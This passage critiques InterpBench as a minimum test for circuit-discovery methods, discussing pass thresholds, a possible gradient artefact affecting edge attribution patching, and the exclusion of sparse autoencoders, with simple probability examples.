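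The claim about testbeds is harder to assess. Gupta and colleagues defend InterpBench as a minimum test, arguing that a method that fails to find circuits in such small models won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Their argument is about failure, but if it is right, passing is also evidence that a method works on large models, unless every method passes. Suppose that 2 out of 10 methods work on large models, and 6 of the 10 pass the test. Both of the methods that work must be among the 6, so passing raises the probability that a method works from 20 to 33 per cent.

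The minimum-test defence needs a pass mark, and the choice of mark makes a large difference. When Tan and colleagues reran the five original methods and evaluated them across all score thresholds, every median edge AUROC was at least 0.848, so all five would pass a lenient standard. But when the methods could select no more connections than the answer key contains, none had a median recall above 0.59. Someone who expected a method to find most of the circuit might fail them all. The defence would then imply that none of them works on large models, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from 16 small networks.

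The defence also assumes that a testbed model is easier than a large model in every way that affects the method. The InterpBench models are easier because each has only one task, but their training may make them harder for some methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which relies on gradients, scored poorly in the original evaluation, possibly because training had made the gradients very small. Yet with suitable replacement values, it came close to the best methods in GPT-2 small. The two results use different measures, so they don't prove that the low score was an artefact, but they make it unsafe to reject EAP based on InterpBench alone.

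A method can also fail because a testbed lacks what the method is designed to find. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders for this reason. This is in effect an exception to their defence, because a sparse autoencoder that failed on these models might still work on a language model.

Even one such failure can make a test uninformative. Suppose an artefact causes one of the two methods that work on large models to fail the test. Then 5 methods pass, and only 1 of them works on large models. The chance that a method works is 20 per cent whether or not we know that it passed, so passing would be no evidence that it works.

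Researchers could check for an artefact by changing the training while keeping the planted circuit the same. For EAP, they could train several versions of each model to different levels of confidence and run the method on each. If EAP's score rose as the gradients became larger, the original failure would be better explained by the training than by an inability to find circuits.
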